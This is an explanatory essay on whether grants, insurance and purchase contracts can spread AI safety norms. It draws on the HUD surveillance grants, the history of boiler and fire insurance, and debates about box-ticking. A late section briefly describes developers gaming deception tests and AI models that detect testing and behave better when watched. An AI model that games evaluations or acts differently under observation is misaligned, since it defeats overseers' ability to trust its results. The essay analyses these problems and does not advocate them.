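# Safety conditions attached to AI money: what funders, insurers and large buyers can require

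## How money comes to carry safety conditions

A funding condition is something a recipient must do to receive or keep a grant, insurance cover or a contract. Foundations, government agencies, insurers and large purchasers have long used such conditions to change how others handle dangerous things, from boilers to laboratory pathogens. Some now attach them to money for artificial intelligence (AI). A payer can do this without the power to fine or prosecute, as long as it is willing to withhold its money and decides early enough what it wants in return.

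The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) decided too late whether its safety grants could pay for facial recognition. HUD gives about $10 million a year to local housing authorities, the public bodies that run housing for low-income tenants, for emergency safety needs, chiefly crime. Under HUD's *Emergency Safety and Security Grants Annual Funding Notification and Application Process* (2022), an authority could spend up to $250,000 on items such as cameras, fencing, window bars and deadbolts. It could not buy patrol cars, pay security guards, or buy security equipment from Huawei or ZTE, two Chinese manufacturers whose equipment Congress had barred grantees from buying with federal money. HUD's terms therefore already banned certain cameras, but facial recognition was on neither the permitted list nor the forbidden one.

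*Eyes on the poor* (MacMillan, 2023), a Washington Post investigation, examined how some authorities used grants from 2019 onwards. Of 41 authorities that told the paper they had bought cameras with HUD money, 11 had systems with facial recognition and six planned to use it. In Scott County, Virginia, officials put up 80 cameras and loaded in photographs of everyone they had barred from the property. In Steubenville, Ohio, footage of a man spitting in a hallway and of a woman removing a laundry cart was presented to a judge in eviction cases. A HUD spokeswoman told MacMillan that the department had never meant the grants to be used to punish tenants over their leases, but that such use "is not a violation of the grant terms."

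On 21 April 2023, after the Post had shown HUD its evidence but before the story ran, HUD barred future recipients from spending these grants on "automated surveillance and facial recognition technology". It defined neither term, and authorities that already had the cameras could keep using them. The ban also covered only one programme. An authority could still buy facial recognition with other HUD money and set its own policy for it, according to HUD's *Written Testimony of the Department of Housing and Urban Development* (2024). Tech Brew (2023) reported that two members of Congress, Maxine Waters and Ayanna Pressley, asked HUD in May 2023 to go further and prohibit facial recognition for surveillance in all public and HUD-assisted housing.

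HUD could only ask housing authorities to limit their use of surveillance in evictions. Monocchio (2023), who then ran HUD's public housing office, wrote to them that surveillance should serve only to identify threats to residents' safety, but the letter named no penalty. Congressional auditors at GAO interviewed ten housing authorities for *Rental Housing* (2025). All ten wanted clearer direction on facial recognition, and six were unsure how to obtain a tenant's consent. By December 2025 HUD had promised written guidance but had given no date for it.

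Bateyko and Levy (2025), in *One Bad NOFO?*, a study of federal grant notices, use the housing case to argue that an agency can plan ahead but can rarely add rules once funding has begun. HUD could sanction anyone who broke its terms, but nobody in Steubenville had broken them.

### Grants, policies and contracts

In a grant, the payer writes nearly all the terms. For a US federal grant, Congress authorises the programme and the agency publishes a notice that sets out who may apply, how reviewers will judge applications and what the money may not buy. The agency can rewrite that notice until it makes the awards. HUD, the federal housing department, did so on 30 May 2025, after that year's applications were in, and required all applicants to reapply, according to PHADA's *ESSG Deadline Extended* (2025), a bulletin from the housing directors' trade association. Once the award is final, the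 notice and the agreement set the recipient's obligations. A private foundation works in much the same way, with fewer formalities. Its staff draft the agreement and often pay in instalments, so a recipient that breaks the terms risks losing the payments still to come.

After a breach, a federal agency usually starts with mild measures. HUD, for example, gives a housing authority 30 to 120 days to fix the problem before imposing sanctions. Under *Remedies for noncompliance* in the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations, an agency can first add conditions to the award. If those cannot fix the problem, it may withhold payments, refuse to cover particular costs, end the award, deny the project further money, or start proceedings to bar the recipient from federal awards. Agencies do claw money back over procedural faults, but they almost never withhold it when a recipient fails to meet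 the substantive requirements of a grant programme, according to *Blank Checks for Black Boxes*, a Federation of American Scientists policy memo on AI in federal grants.

The White House budget office also wants agencies to be able to end grants when the recipient has not breached any condition. In May 2026, it and 41 other agencies and departments proposed rewriting the common rules for grants, according to the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026). Agencies could then end an award that "no longer advances agency priorities or the national interest". *OMB Calls for More Agency Discretion New Compliance Mandates in Proposed Grant* traces this provision to the government's existing right to cancel purchase contracts for its own convenience. Congress was still blocking the new rules in mid-November, according to Federal News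 Network's *Congress needs to decide whether it'll continue to block the administration's planned* (2026). Such a power would have let HUD cut off Steubenville without any rule about cameras. It would also let an agency drop a recipient that had kept all its safety promises, so recipients would have less reason to work at keeping them.

A customer applying for insurance answers questions about its business and its precautions. The insurer's underwriters use the answers to assess the customer's risk, decide whether to offer cover, and set the price, the policy limit (the most the insurer will pay) and the exclusions (clauses that remove a kind of loss from the cover). The insurer normally drafts these terms, though a big customer with a good broker can bargain over them. An insurer can impose a safety condition by refusing to quote until the customer adopts a precaution, charging less if the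 customer adopts it, or making it a term of the policy. It can also exclude the risk, as some insurers now do with AI, but an exclusion doesn't require the customer to take any precautions.

Commercial policies commonly last a year. During that year the insurer has little room to change the terms on its own, but at renewal it can ask new questions and rewrite any term. This gives it a regular chance to update its conditions as AI changes, which a three-year grant does not offer. Most of its remedies come late, because the insurer probably looks for a breach or a false answer only after something has gone wrong. If the customer breached a term, the insurer may be able to refuse a claim. If the customer gave a false answer that mattered to the underwriting, the law in many places lets the insurer cancel the policy as though it had never existed. The insurer can also decline to renew, without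 having to prove a breach.

In a purchase contract, the side that needs the deal less writes the conditions. A government department or a large company publishes its requirements, invites bids and expects suppliers to sign its terms, while a small firm that wants an AI model accepts the supplier's terms. Both sides generally have to sign later changes, although government contracts often let the buyer order some changes alone and pay for the extra work. A buyer that finds a breach can reject the product, hold back payment, claim damages or terminate the contract. If there are other suppliers, threatening to buy from one of them next time is often more practical.

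Purchase contracts can also reach companies that the buyer never deals with. A flow-down clause obliges a supplier to impose the same requirement on its own suppliers. For example, a hospital might buy a diagnostic tool from a small software firm that built it on a model from a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models). The hospital wants evidence that someone has tested the model for a certain failure. It has no contract with the developer, so it writes the requirement into its contract with the software firm, along with a clause that the firm must pass it on to the developer. If the developer refuses, the firm must find another model or lose the hospital's business. Either way, the hospital has no claim against the developer. The requirement therefore depends on the software firm getting the developer to agree, even though the firm has the least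 bargaining power of the three.

### What a condition can require

A document is the easiest thing to require. In one of several examples in Bateyko and Levy, a 2024 Department of Energy programme asked applicants to describe the methods they would use for AI work and the people who would be responsible for it. Reviewers can check such a requirement in minutes because they only need to see whether the description is there. They learn what the applicant intends, but little about what happens after the money arrives.

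A condition can instead require a process. When federal agencies buy AI for a "high-impact" use, for instance in policing or medicine, current White House rules require testing before deployment and monitoring afterwards. The rules don't cover grants. A process requirement comes closer to the conduct the payer cares about, but someone can still run a test badly or ignore the results.

Paying for a measured result avoids that problem but creates another, because people can score well on a measure without producing anything useful. The National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Justice Department, held a contest to forecast which people would reoffend, and judged the entries on set metrics. Researchers quoted by the Federation of American Scientists argued that the contest rewarded exploiting the metrics and produced trivial solutions that could not work in practice. Designing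 a measure that stays reliable when people are paid to score well on it is a technical problem, and nobody has such a measure for many of the properties that matter in AI safety.

The last kind of requirement is access for an inspector. In 2018 the same institute offered funding for AI tools to combat human trafficking, and required recipients to hand over their prototypes at the end of the award for a third party to audit. Of the four kinds of requirement, this is the most likely to reveal something the recipient did not volunteer. It is also the most expensive and needs an auditor who understands the system. In that programme, the audit came as the award was ending, when the institute had little money left to withhold.

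For any condition, the payer must decide what proof of compliance to accept. An attestation is a recipient's own signed statement that it meets a requirement, while a third-party audit is a check by someone independent of the recipient. Verkada, which made the cameras in Steubenville and Scott County, relies on something close to an attestation. MacMillan reported that new customers must tick a box confirming that they will use facial recognition in line with local laws before the feature switches on. Some payers use neither method. The Justice Department made compliance with civil rights laws a condition of its grants for predictive policing, software that forecasts crime, but senators later found that it had failed to check whether recipients' use of AI complied.

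Box-ticking means meeting the wording of a requirement without changing the practice it was meant to change. A company that changes what it does and truthfully signs an attestation is not box-ticking. Steubenville was not a case of box-ticking either, because HUD had written no requirement to meet. Box-ticking calls for better checking and a missing requirement calls for better drafting, though critics of funding conditions sometimes confuse the two problems.

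The conditions of most interest for advanced AI concern the system itself, whereas HUD's ban concerned what people do with a camera that works as its maker intended. An alignment-relevant norm is a practice that bears on whether an AI system does what it should, such as testing for deception, publishing safety evaluations or limiting how far the system can act without a person's approval. A payer could write such a norm in any of the four forms. It could ask a developer for its published evaluation, require a deception test before each release, set a maximum rate of deceptive answers on an agreed test, or insist that outside testers have access to the model.

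### Payers and lawmakers

A private payer can turn down an applicant for almost any lawful reason and need not explain why. A government has a larger budget but less freedom. Its agencies need authority from the legislature for the conditions they set, and a new administration can reverse them. In both cases, the other side can refuse the offer. In September 2023, HUD made its security grants to 56 of the country's roughly 3,300 housing authorities. In New Bedford, Massachusetts, officials used software to search months of footage for movement at one tenant's door. New Bedford had paid for its cameras from its ordinary annual budget, so changing the terms of the security grants would not have affected them.

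A government can impose requirements by law without offering anything in return. In 2022, at a time when companies in Illinois and Texas faced charges under state laws on biometric data, Verkada switched off facial recognition in its cameras in both states. The change affected its customers there regardless of who had paid for the equipment. Laws can also leave gaps. Virginia had restricted live facial tracking by the police, but the state senator who wrote the statute thought it probably did not cover Scott County's housing authority. A law can also set conditions on money, as Congress did with the Huawei and ZTE ban, which limits what federal money may buy.

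Supporters of funding conditions expect them to spread alignment-relevant norms through the AI industry sooner than legislation could, because a payer can change its terms at the next grant round or renewal. Sceptics expect developers to sign a lot of paperwork and change little about what they do. Others think private conditions work only where the law backs them, by making someone liable for harm or by requiring insurance. Much of the disagreement is about facts specific to particular payers: whether frontier developers need anyone's grant or insurance policy enough to accept its terms, whether an insurer can tell a careful developer from a careless one, and whether a demanding buyer can get suppliers to change their products as well as their answers on its forms.

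## The case that payers can spread safety norms faster than law

Supporters of funding conditions point first to how few payers there are. In 1875 the members of one trade association, the National Board of Fire Underwriters, collected more than 90 percent of America's insurance premiums (Crawford and Goh, 2025, *Insurance for Physical Climate Risk Management*). If those members agreed on a rule for chimneys, almost anyone who wanted to insure a building would have to follow it.

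A private payer can adopt a safety condition without new legislation, and a public agency can often do so under powers it already has, as the US National Institutes of Health did in 1976 when it attached safety rules for recombinant DNA research to its grants. The condition takes effect at each recipient's next renewal, and flow-down clauses extend it to the recipient's suppliers. By the following renewal, the payer has some claims or test results. It can then drop a precaution that did little and add one it had overlooked, whereas lawmakers would have to pass another statute to make such corrections.

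*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the think tank CSIS, makes the boldest claim about speed. It concludes that on cybersecurity, insurance was "the only regulator that operated at the speed of the technology." Congress debated the issue from the mid-1990s into the 2020s and passed only narrow laws, while insurers' requirements shaped what companies did.

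CSIS also gives an example of how much a business can depend on insurance. Nearly all major oil ports require tankers to be insured against spills and collisions. In 2012 the United States and its European allies used sanctions to deny that insurance to ships carrying Iranian crude. The ships could no longer unload, and Iran's exports fell sharply. Although governments gave the order, they did not need a navy to enforce it.

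### Insurers as regulators

Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) argue in *Outsourcing Regulation* that insurance can improve safety, although economists have often treated it as bad for safety because of moral hazard, the weaker incentive to take care once someone else bears the loss. Once a customer has paid the premium, the insurer gains from each covered loss it prevents. It also sees thousands of accidents where a customer sees one or two, so it often knows better which precautions are worth paying for.

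Suppose $1,000 of work on a factory's sprinklers would cut its expected fire losses by $3,000. An insurer can require the work, take $2,000 off the premium, and leave both itself and the factory $1,000 better off. A rival that hasn't noticed this must charge the old price and may lose the customer. On this account, competition pushes insurers to look for cheap precautions and require them.

Ben-Shahar and Logue list eleven tools, seven of which insurers use before a loss. Insurers charge careful customers less, make customers bear part of each loss through deductibles and copayments, and refuse the worst risks. They coach customers, for example by sending engineers to examine a landfill when they insure against pollution, and require them to follow private safety codes that can be stricter than the law. They also pay for research, such as crash tests, and lobby governments to make precautions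 compulsory.

Insurers use the other four tools after a loss. Claims staff turn vague legal standards into simple rules, for instance by presuming that the rear driver caused a rear-end collision. Policies require customers to limit the damage after an accident. The last two tools are exclusions and the power to cancel a policy over a false answer on the application. Checking answers only when a claim arrives costs an insurer much less than checking every applicant beforehand.

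Insurers can also encourage precautions that mainly help other people. In a condensed version of their paper for the Cato Institute, Ben-Shahar and Logue give the example of Lojack, a hidden transmitter that helps police find stolen cars. It deters car theft in general, but its buyer gets nothing for protecting the neighbours. An insurer that also covers the neighbours benefits, and insurers often give a 20 percent discount for fitting one. An AI insurer with many customers might have a similar reason to pay for safety research that no single developer would fund.

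Insurers usually offer a menu of precautions and prices, whereas regulators tend to impose one rule on everyone. Ben-Shahar and Logue count this as an advantage of insurance, but for frontier AI it could be a weakness. A developer in a hurry might pay a higher premium and skip the deception test, and the people exposed to the system would have no say in that choice. The insurer could prevent this only by refusing cover altogether.

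Much of their evidence consists of examples of what insurers do. They also cite some direct evidence of fewer injuries. It comes from workers' compensation, where insurers adjust an employer's premium to its accident record, and the improvement is clearest at larger firms. They accept that insurers' interests sometimes differ from society's.

### The argument for AI

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, has built a business on similar reasoning. It offers a safety standard for AI agents (AIUC-1), audits against it, and liability insurance (Fortune, 2025). The auditors try to make an agent leak data, invent facts or act dangerously, and the price of insurance depends on how safe the system is.

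AIUC expects each part of this package to strengthen the others. The standard gives auditors something to test against. The audit gives the insurer the private information about the product that it needs to set a price. Vendors put up with both because they want to sell to large companies. Trout, Dattani and Kvist argue in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that those companies want a supplier with insurance, and that the insurer wants safeguards before it will offer cover. Insurance claims should later reveal where the standard fell short. Dattani and Kvist co-founded AIUC and Trout was consulting for it, so all three had a commercial interest in the argument.

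Trout and colleagues cite copyright as an early sign that payers can spread norms quickly. In late 2023 Microsoft promised to cover customers sued over material its AI tools produced, and within months OpenAI, Adobe and others had made similar promises. Smaller vendors bought insurance to match these promises. The episode shows that buyers care who pays for a loss, and that a contract term can spread through an industry in months. It is weaker evidence about safety, since a company can promise to pay for lawsuits without changing its model. Trout and colleagues also concede that nobody yet has good models of the risks from frontier AI, without which an insurer can't tell which precautions justify a discount.

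Most of the insurance market is retreating from AI for now. In 2026 more than 60 American insurers asked to exclude AI from their policies, and state commissioners had approved over 80 percent of such requests by April, according to CSIS. In *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, Riedenstein (2025) argues that even a retreat could help, because companies left without cover will want clearer safety standards to win it back. That seems plausible for a bank or hospital that needs cover to operate, but only if some insurer eventually says what it would accept.

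### Fire and boilers

Trout and colleagues trace the model to the Philadelphia Contributionship, a mutual insurer (one owned by its policyholders) that Benjamin Franklin founded in 1752. They call it America's first fire mutual, but the historian Dalit Baranoff describes an earlier one in Charleston, which opened in 1735 and closed after a major fire in 1741. The Contributionship stopped insuring wooden buildings in 1769, which encouraged people to build in brick, according to the Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *Philadelphia Contributionship*. But a timeline in Philadelphia Architects and Buildings' *The Philadelphia Contributionship* shows that in 1795 it joined other insurers in petitioning the city to ban wooden buildings in crowded districts, so people were evidently still putting up wooden houses 26 years after it stopped insuring them.

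Boiler insurance has better figures. In April 1865, boilers exploded on the steamship Sultana and more than 1,500 people died. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened the next year. According to Munich Re, which now owns the company, its founders cared mainly about inspection and saw insurance as a way to get owners to agree to it. *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, a paper by Fitch from about 1916, reports that inspection took about half of boiler insurance premiums. In 1915 alone, inspectors found 178,992 defects and judged 22,077 of them dangerous. Fitch thought correcting them had probably averted some disastrous explosions.

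However, national totals did not fall for a long time. Hartford's records for 1880 show 170 explosions and 259 deaths across the United States, according to *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, an 1881 *Scientific American* article. The engineering handbook *Steam* gives 198 explosions for 1887 and a similar ten-year average. By 1890 the country had some 100,000 boilers, and they were "not much safer", according to *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. It counts more than 2,000 explosions in the society's first decade, or roughly one boiler in 500 each year. The number of boilers was growing, so a steady total may hide a falling risk per boiler. The totals also mix insured boilers with uninsured ones, so they can't be used to isolate Hartford's effect.

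Private conditions on boiler safety came before boiler law. In March 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. Engineers from ASME then drafted rules on pressure and construction, which the state legislature endorsed, and in 1914 ASME published its first national Boiler Code. By then, insurers had been inspecting American boilers for nearly half a century.

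Other boilers became safer with little help from insurers. Most locomotive boilers were uninsured, and Fitch noticed fewer explosions among them soon after federal regulators took control of their design, construction and inspection. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, a statistical study of steamboats, finds that safety per person-mile improved steadily from the beginning, with a sharp initial drop in explosions after an 1852 law. It suggests that federal research on boilers may have mattered more than federal rules. Competent inspection probably prevents explosions, but the inspector doesn't have to work for an insurer.

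Fire insurers influenced the rules themselves more clearly. The National Board of Fire Underwriters published a model building law in 1891, an electrical code in 1897 and a full building code in 1905, which many towns adopted whole or in part. In 1896 fire underwriters founded the National Fire Protection Association, whose codes American states and cities still write into law. After a fire in Baltimore in 1904 caused more than $50 million of losses, the National Board paid for a study of 55 large cities. Crawford and Goh write that within 18 months of the first report, 43 of those cities had spent $5 million on their fire defences. Few legislatures could have moved so many cities so quickly, though the Baltimore fire must also have made cities more willing to act.

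Insurers helped spread product safety standards through Underwriters Laboratories (UL). Its founder, William Henry Merrill, had inspected wiring for insurers at the 1893 Chicago World's Fair, and they then funded his laboratory. In 1895 he and a small staff ran 75 tests on a budget of $3,000. By 1922 some 500 million products carried the UL label, according to Lytton's *Competitive Third-Party Regulation* (2014). Insurers made cover conditional on UL-approved building materials, manufacturers advertised the label, and local governments copied UL's standards into their building codes.

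It is hard to say how much of the fall in fires is due to insurers. Crawford and Goh note that American home fires fell by 54 percent between 1980 and 2023, and attribute much of this to codes and standards that grew out of insurers' early work. But that decline starts some eighty years after the first codes, and they don't separate the insurers' part from everything that happened in between. Lytton cites the historian Scott Gabriel Knowles for the view that UL led the way in making materials and products less likely to burn, but acknowledges that this rests on very general assessments. Baranoff credits better construction and firefighting, both of which insurers influenced, with ending the great city fires. She credits insurers' cooperation over prices with raising the share of claims they paid, from about 40 percent after the Chicago fire of 1871 to around 90 percent after the San Francisco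 fire of 1906.

The historical record therefore supports the claim that insurers can spread a standard widely, sometimes before the law requires it, but it does not show how many accidents insurers prevented.

### What the argument depends on

A safety condition works only if recipients have trouble finding money without it. The strong cases in *Encouraging Insurers to Regulate* (Logue 2015) are ones where people cannot do without insurance. Most home buyers need a mortgage, lenders insist on home insurance, and most states require drivers to insure. Frontier developers may depend less on insurance. OpenAI's cover reportedly stops at about $300 million, and Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds, according to CSIS. A company that can pay on that scale may decide it does not need an insurer's approval, although it would still need its customers'.

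The payer must also be able to check whether the recipient follows the practice. A boiler inspector could look for corrosion and cracked plates, and UL could test a lamp on a bench. Insurers today often cannot tell which AI models a customer runs, or whether the controls the customer describes exist. To check a norm such as a limit on what a system does without a person's approval, an auditor would have to examine the system in use, and again after it changed.

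Lastly, the payer must lose something when harm occurs. Ben-Shahar and Logue show that in states where drivers mostly claim from their own insurers, those insurers have little financial reason to discourage heavy vehicles that protect the driver but endanger others. Policy limits have a similar effect. According to CSIS, specialist AI policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. An insurer with a $50 million limit loses the same amount in a $50 million accident as in a $50 billion one, so it has no more financial reason to prevent the larger accident than the smaller one, unless the same failure would produce claims from many customers at once.

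This part of the argument applies less well to grantmakers and buyers. HUD paid for Steubenville's cameras but lost nothing when tenants faced eviction. A hospital that buys a faulty diagnostic tool may well have to compensate patients, so it has more reason to check the tool. Foundations may care a great deal about safety for its own sake, but the theory of insurers as regulators gives no reason to expect them to.

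### Whether competition loosens the terms

Payers who want customers have a reason to ask less of them. In 1781 Philadelphia's Contributionship stopped insuring houses with trees nearby, because trees could feed a fire and got in the way of the hoses. Sixty-one men who wanted to keep their trees met at a coffee house in 1784 and set up a rival, known as the Green Tree, according to Penn Libraries. It lasted until 1997, which suggests that the original ban may have been too strict, an error that competition ought to correct.

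Kvist answers the objection in a July 2025 thread that the crypto exchange OKX reposted, arguing that insurers that overstate a risk lose customers to their rivals and those that understate it go bankrupt. Boiler insurance fits this fairly well. Hartford had no American competitor for 17 years, and the first, founded in 1883, went out of business after what Fitch called a "brief and somewhat erratic career." Fitch also warned that an insurer that saved money on inspections risked a much larger rise in claims. Because boilers exploded every few days somewhere in the country, a careless insurer could expect to discover its mistake soon.

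City fires were much rarer, and the threat of bankruptcy did not keep fire insurers careful. In the 1860s, Baranoff writes, competition held premiums too low to pay for a disaster that might come once or twice in a generation. The National Board tried to set common rates from 1866, but its members had given up by 1870. The Chicago fire then bankrupted 68 insurers, and the Boston fire of 1872 bankrupted another 32. The survivors tried again to fix rates, but that effort collapsed within a few years. Common rates did not hold until the 1880s, when local agents formed price-setting cartels. With less pressure to undercut one another, they could afford to inspect buildings, share data and charge more for defects such as missing fire doors. Customers disliked the higher prices, and by 1906 nineteen states had passed laws against the cartels.

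So the objection is strongest where losses are rare and enormous. An insurer that underestimates the risk from customer-service chatbots will probably see the claims within a year or two, but one that underestimates the chance of a catastrophe from a frontier model could undercut careful rivals for a decade before anyone discovered the mistake.

Payers can compete on price without competing on safety by sharing a single trusted tester. UL charged manufacturers the same fee whether a product passed or failed, rotated its inspectors in larger regions, forbade gifts, and submitted its results to councils whose members had no commercial interest in the products. But manufacturers still paid for the testing, so a tester with weaker rules might have attracted them by passing products more easily. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* raises the same worry about AI, where current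 proposals would typically let developers choose and pay the bodies that certify them. It proposes compulsory insurance as the remedy, but that would require legislation, which private conditions are supposed to outpace.

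## The case that conditions mostly produce paperwork

Payers can spread a rule through a whole industry, as fire insurers did with building codes, without making anyone more careful. Insurance-law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz make this objection in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). They call the opposing view, held by Ben-Shahar and Logue, the "regulation thesis" and think its supporters mistake damage control for safety.

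Their main complaint is about the baseline. They think an insurer's conditions almost always do no more than limit the moral hazard that the insurance itself creates. Suppose an uninsured factory would lose $100,000 a year to fire. Once it is insured, its owners become careless and expected losses rise to $130,000, until the insurer's inspections bring them down to $110,000. The insurer can truthfully report that its conditions saved $20,000, but fires still cost $10,000 more than if the factory had never bought a policy. By this test, the defects that Hartford's boiler inspectors found in 1915 prove less than they seem to, because nobody knows how many of them the owners would have found themselves without insurance.

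This complaint applies only to insurance. A foundation making a grant or a hospital buying software doesn't usually cover the other side's losses, so its conditions have much less moral hazard to offset.

Abraham and Schwarcz also describe insurers that failed to improve safety for other reasons. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists several: insurers did not coordinate with one another, underpriced coverage to win market share, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information to avoid liability.

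Competition can also discourage an insurer from paying for prevention. *Dynamic Prevention in Short Term Insurance Contracts* presents an economic model in which insurers know better than their customers how to prevent catastrophic losses. Once an insurer has paid for a lasting improvement, the customer can demand a lower price or move to a rival. These insurers foresee this and delay the investment. Annual renewal has advantages for the insurer, but it makes it easier for the customer to leave.

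*Managing Catastrophe Risk*, published by the Cato Institute in 2000, reports that few insurers offered discounts for buildings strengthened against hurricanes and earthquakes. Ben-Shahar and Logue would instead expect insurers to reward any precaution that saves more than it costs. Few owners strengthened their buildings voluntarily, and builders had little reason to do it because buyers undervalued the work.

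An insurer can also tolerate high losses if it can predict them and set premiums to cover them. The LPE Project's *Insurance Risk and Democratic Police Reform* argues that insurers of American police forces are likely to oppose some reforms because they make the cost of misconduct harder to price. An AI insurer might likewise prefer a familiar safeguard of modest value to a better one with no claims history. *The Dark Side of Insurance* suggests that insurers may even gain from making the world riskier, because risk creates demand for insurance. But fire insurers paid for Underwriters Laboratories and wrote building codes, which is hard to reconcile with that claim.

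Liability is the main reason safety conditions produce paperwork. An insurer that covers lawsuits can reduce its losses by making accidents rarer or by making lawsuits harder for plaintiffs to win. A document showing that the customer followed a procedure helps defend against a lawsuit even if the procedure doesn't prevent accidents. The insurer and the customer therefore both have a reason to want the document without checking whether the procedure works.

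Abraham has since become more optimistic that companies will be able to insure against AI risks. Sharkey and Abraham (2025), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, expect the market to supply the cover, as it has for earlier kinds of liability. Even if it does, the cover may not make AI safer.

### Why AI might be no easier

Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, apply the argument to AI in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025). They respond to a popular proposal to give AI companies a reason to prevent harm by making them liable for the harm their systems cause. The companies would buy insurance against that liability, so their incentive to prevent harm would depend largely on how insurers priced it. Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to set premiums mostly by a company's size and industry, as they say cyber insurers do.

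If two developers of the same size pay the same premium, but one spends $5 million a year on safety testing and the other spends nothing, the insurer keeps most of what the testing saves in claims. The insurance gives the developer that tests no reason to do so, though the developer may have other reasons, such as its reputation.

They expect crude prices partly because data on AI failures is incomplete. Many failures don't have to be reported, and companies would rather not publicise them. Even the victim may not know that AI was involved, for instance when an attacker has used it to write malware. Past failures may also be a poor guide to future ones, because the systems change so fast.

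A good inspection could make up for some of the missing data, but it requires specialists whom most insurers do not employ. Customers and brokers also press for a quick, undemanding assessment, and an insurer that insists on more may lose the business, so it is easier to send a questionnaire.

The inspector would also need to know what to look for. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, see little agreement on how to make many AI systems safe, beyond broad ideas such as audits and red teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave). Many companies also rely on the same few models, so one fault could bring claims from a large share of an insurer's customers at once. Insurers protect themselves by limiting the cover they sell, and some AI companies may then ignore the largest risks.

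Schwarcz and Wolff allow for exceptions. Crashes of driverless cars are public and fairly frequent, so insurers may learn to price the risk well. AI failures are also often accidents, whereas cybersecurity incidents are nearly always attacks by people who adapt to the defences. That should make AI failures easier to predict, but Schwarcz and Wolff think the pace of AI development mostly cancels this advantage.

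In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) replies that insurers do not have to wait for accidents, because they can red-team a live AI system cheaply. Trout, who now works for AIUC, also points to nuclear power. In the 1970s insurers estimated one serious incident per roughly 400 reactor-years, which turned out to be about right, while a government report had estimated one per 20,000. This is good evidence that insurers can price a new risk across an industry, but it does not show that they could tell a careful plant from a careless one. Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers can make that distinction for AI.

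Even crude premiums would rise as a developer deployed its systems more widely, and Trout thinks this would slow a reckless race. It might, but a premium that depends only on scale gives a developer no reason to deploy more carefully. Trout also wants insurers to require a robust safety standard before they sell a policy, but they would still have to check that customers met it.

Schwarcz and Wolff want governments to require incident reports, audits and tests instead. They concede that regulators don't know which safeguards to demand either. That objection applies to anyone who writes safety rules for AI, but a government can at least compel companies to report what went wrong.

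### How rules separate from the work

An organisation can adopt a rule sincerely and carry on much as before. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977), a founding paper in the sociology of organisations, argues that companies, schools and hospitals create many of their departments and procedures because outsiders expect them. A firm without a safety department looks negligent to courts, insurers and investors, so having one helps the firm to raise money and survive, whether or not the department prevents any accidents.

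But general rules often fit particular jobs badly, and different outsiders may demand incompatible things. If managers enforced every rule, they would slow the work down, and if they checked closely, they would create a public record of their own failures. So they keep the rules on paper and let staff sort out the work informally, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. No one has to lie, because staff and managers can all assume that their colleagues are doing their jobs properly.

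Accreditors, trustees and government agencies also tend to accept credentials at face value, according to Meyer and Rowan, because an inspection implies distrust and may reveal something awkward. American states often insisted on evaluating the special education and welfare programmes they created, but ordinarily did not evaluate the ones they funded routinely. Payers might likewise check a safety condition closely in its first year and rarely by its fifth.

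Decoupling should be weaker where outsiders can judge the product. Meyer and Rowan contrast cars, which customers and governments can inspect one by one, with schools and research units, whose output is hard to appraise. Customers can see whether an AI model writes working code, but not whether it would deceive someone in a situation nobody has tried. If the theory is right, a developer could test its model's coding rigorously but test for deception only for show. The 1977 paper supports the theory with examples and proposes studies to test it.

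Inspections can also become a formality. Power (1999), in *The Audit Society*, argues that what people demand of audits fits badly with what audits can deliver, and that auditing imposes its own values on the organisations being audited. An auditor needs a trail of forms and sign-offs, so staff spend time producing one. A safety researcher might spend a week documenting a routine test instead of investigating an odd result that no form covers. Talesh, in *Insuring Cyberinsecurity*, applies a similar theory to insurers, calling them "symbolic regulators" whose services make customers look responsible without making their data much safer.

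### When a good score earns money

A payer usually can't observe safety directly, so it picks something it can observe, such as how often a model gives deceptive answers on a known test. As long as nothing depends on the score, a developer that does well has probably taken care in general. Once a good score brings a discount or a contract, developers have a reason to look for easier ways to get one. They can train the model on questions like those in the test, run the test ten times and report the best result, or submit a more cautious version than the one they sell. The score then goes up, but the payer learns less from it. Economists call this Goodhart's law, and critics saw it in the Justice Department's contest to forecast reoffending.

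Alignment-relevant norms are especially exposed to this. There are few agreed tests, so a developer required to "test for deception" can pick an easy one. A model may also pick up cues that it is being tested and behave better than it does with ordinary users, whereas a boiler has the same cracks whether or not an inspector is present. An honest developer could therefore run a real test, report the result accurately and still mislead the insurer. Trout expects AI insurers to face fewer adaptive opponents than cyber insurers do, at least "where AI systems aren't scheming against their creators", but developers run deception tests partly to find out whether their systems are scheming.

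A payer can make a test harder to game by keeping the questions secret, changing them often and testing the version that customers use. This requires people who can design new tests and access to the system, so it costs far more than a form. It also may not work on a model that can detect when it is being tested.

### A questionnaire in numbers

Suppose 100 companies apply to an insurer that asks whether they run a certain safety test. Sixty run it and say so. Of the other 40, 70 percent, or 28, falsely say they do. So 60 of the 88 yeses, or about 68 percent, are true. If the insurer had assumed that every applicant ran the test, it would have been right 60 percent of the time.

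The insurer can use the form to identify only the 12 companies that admit they do not run the test. If it turns them away, it punishes them for being honest while insuring the 28 that lied, and the 12 will have a reason to lie next year.

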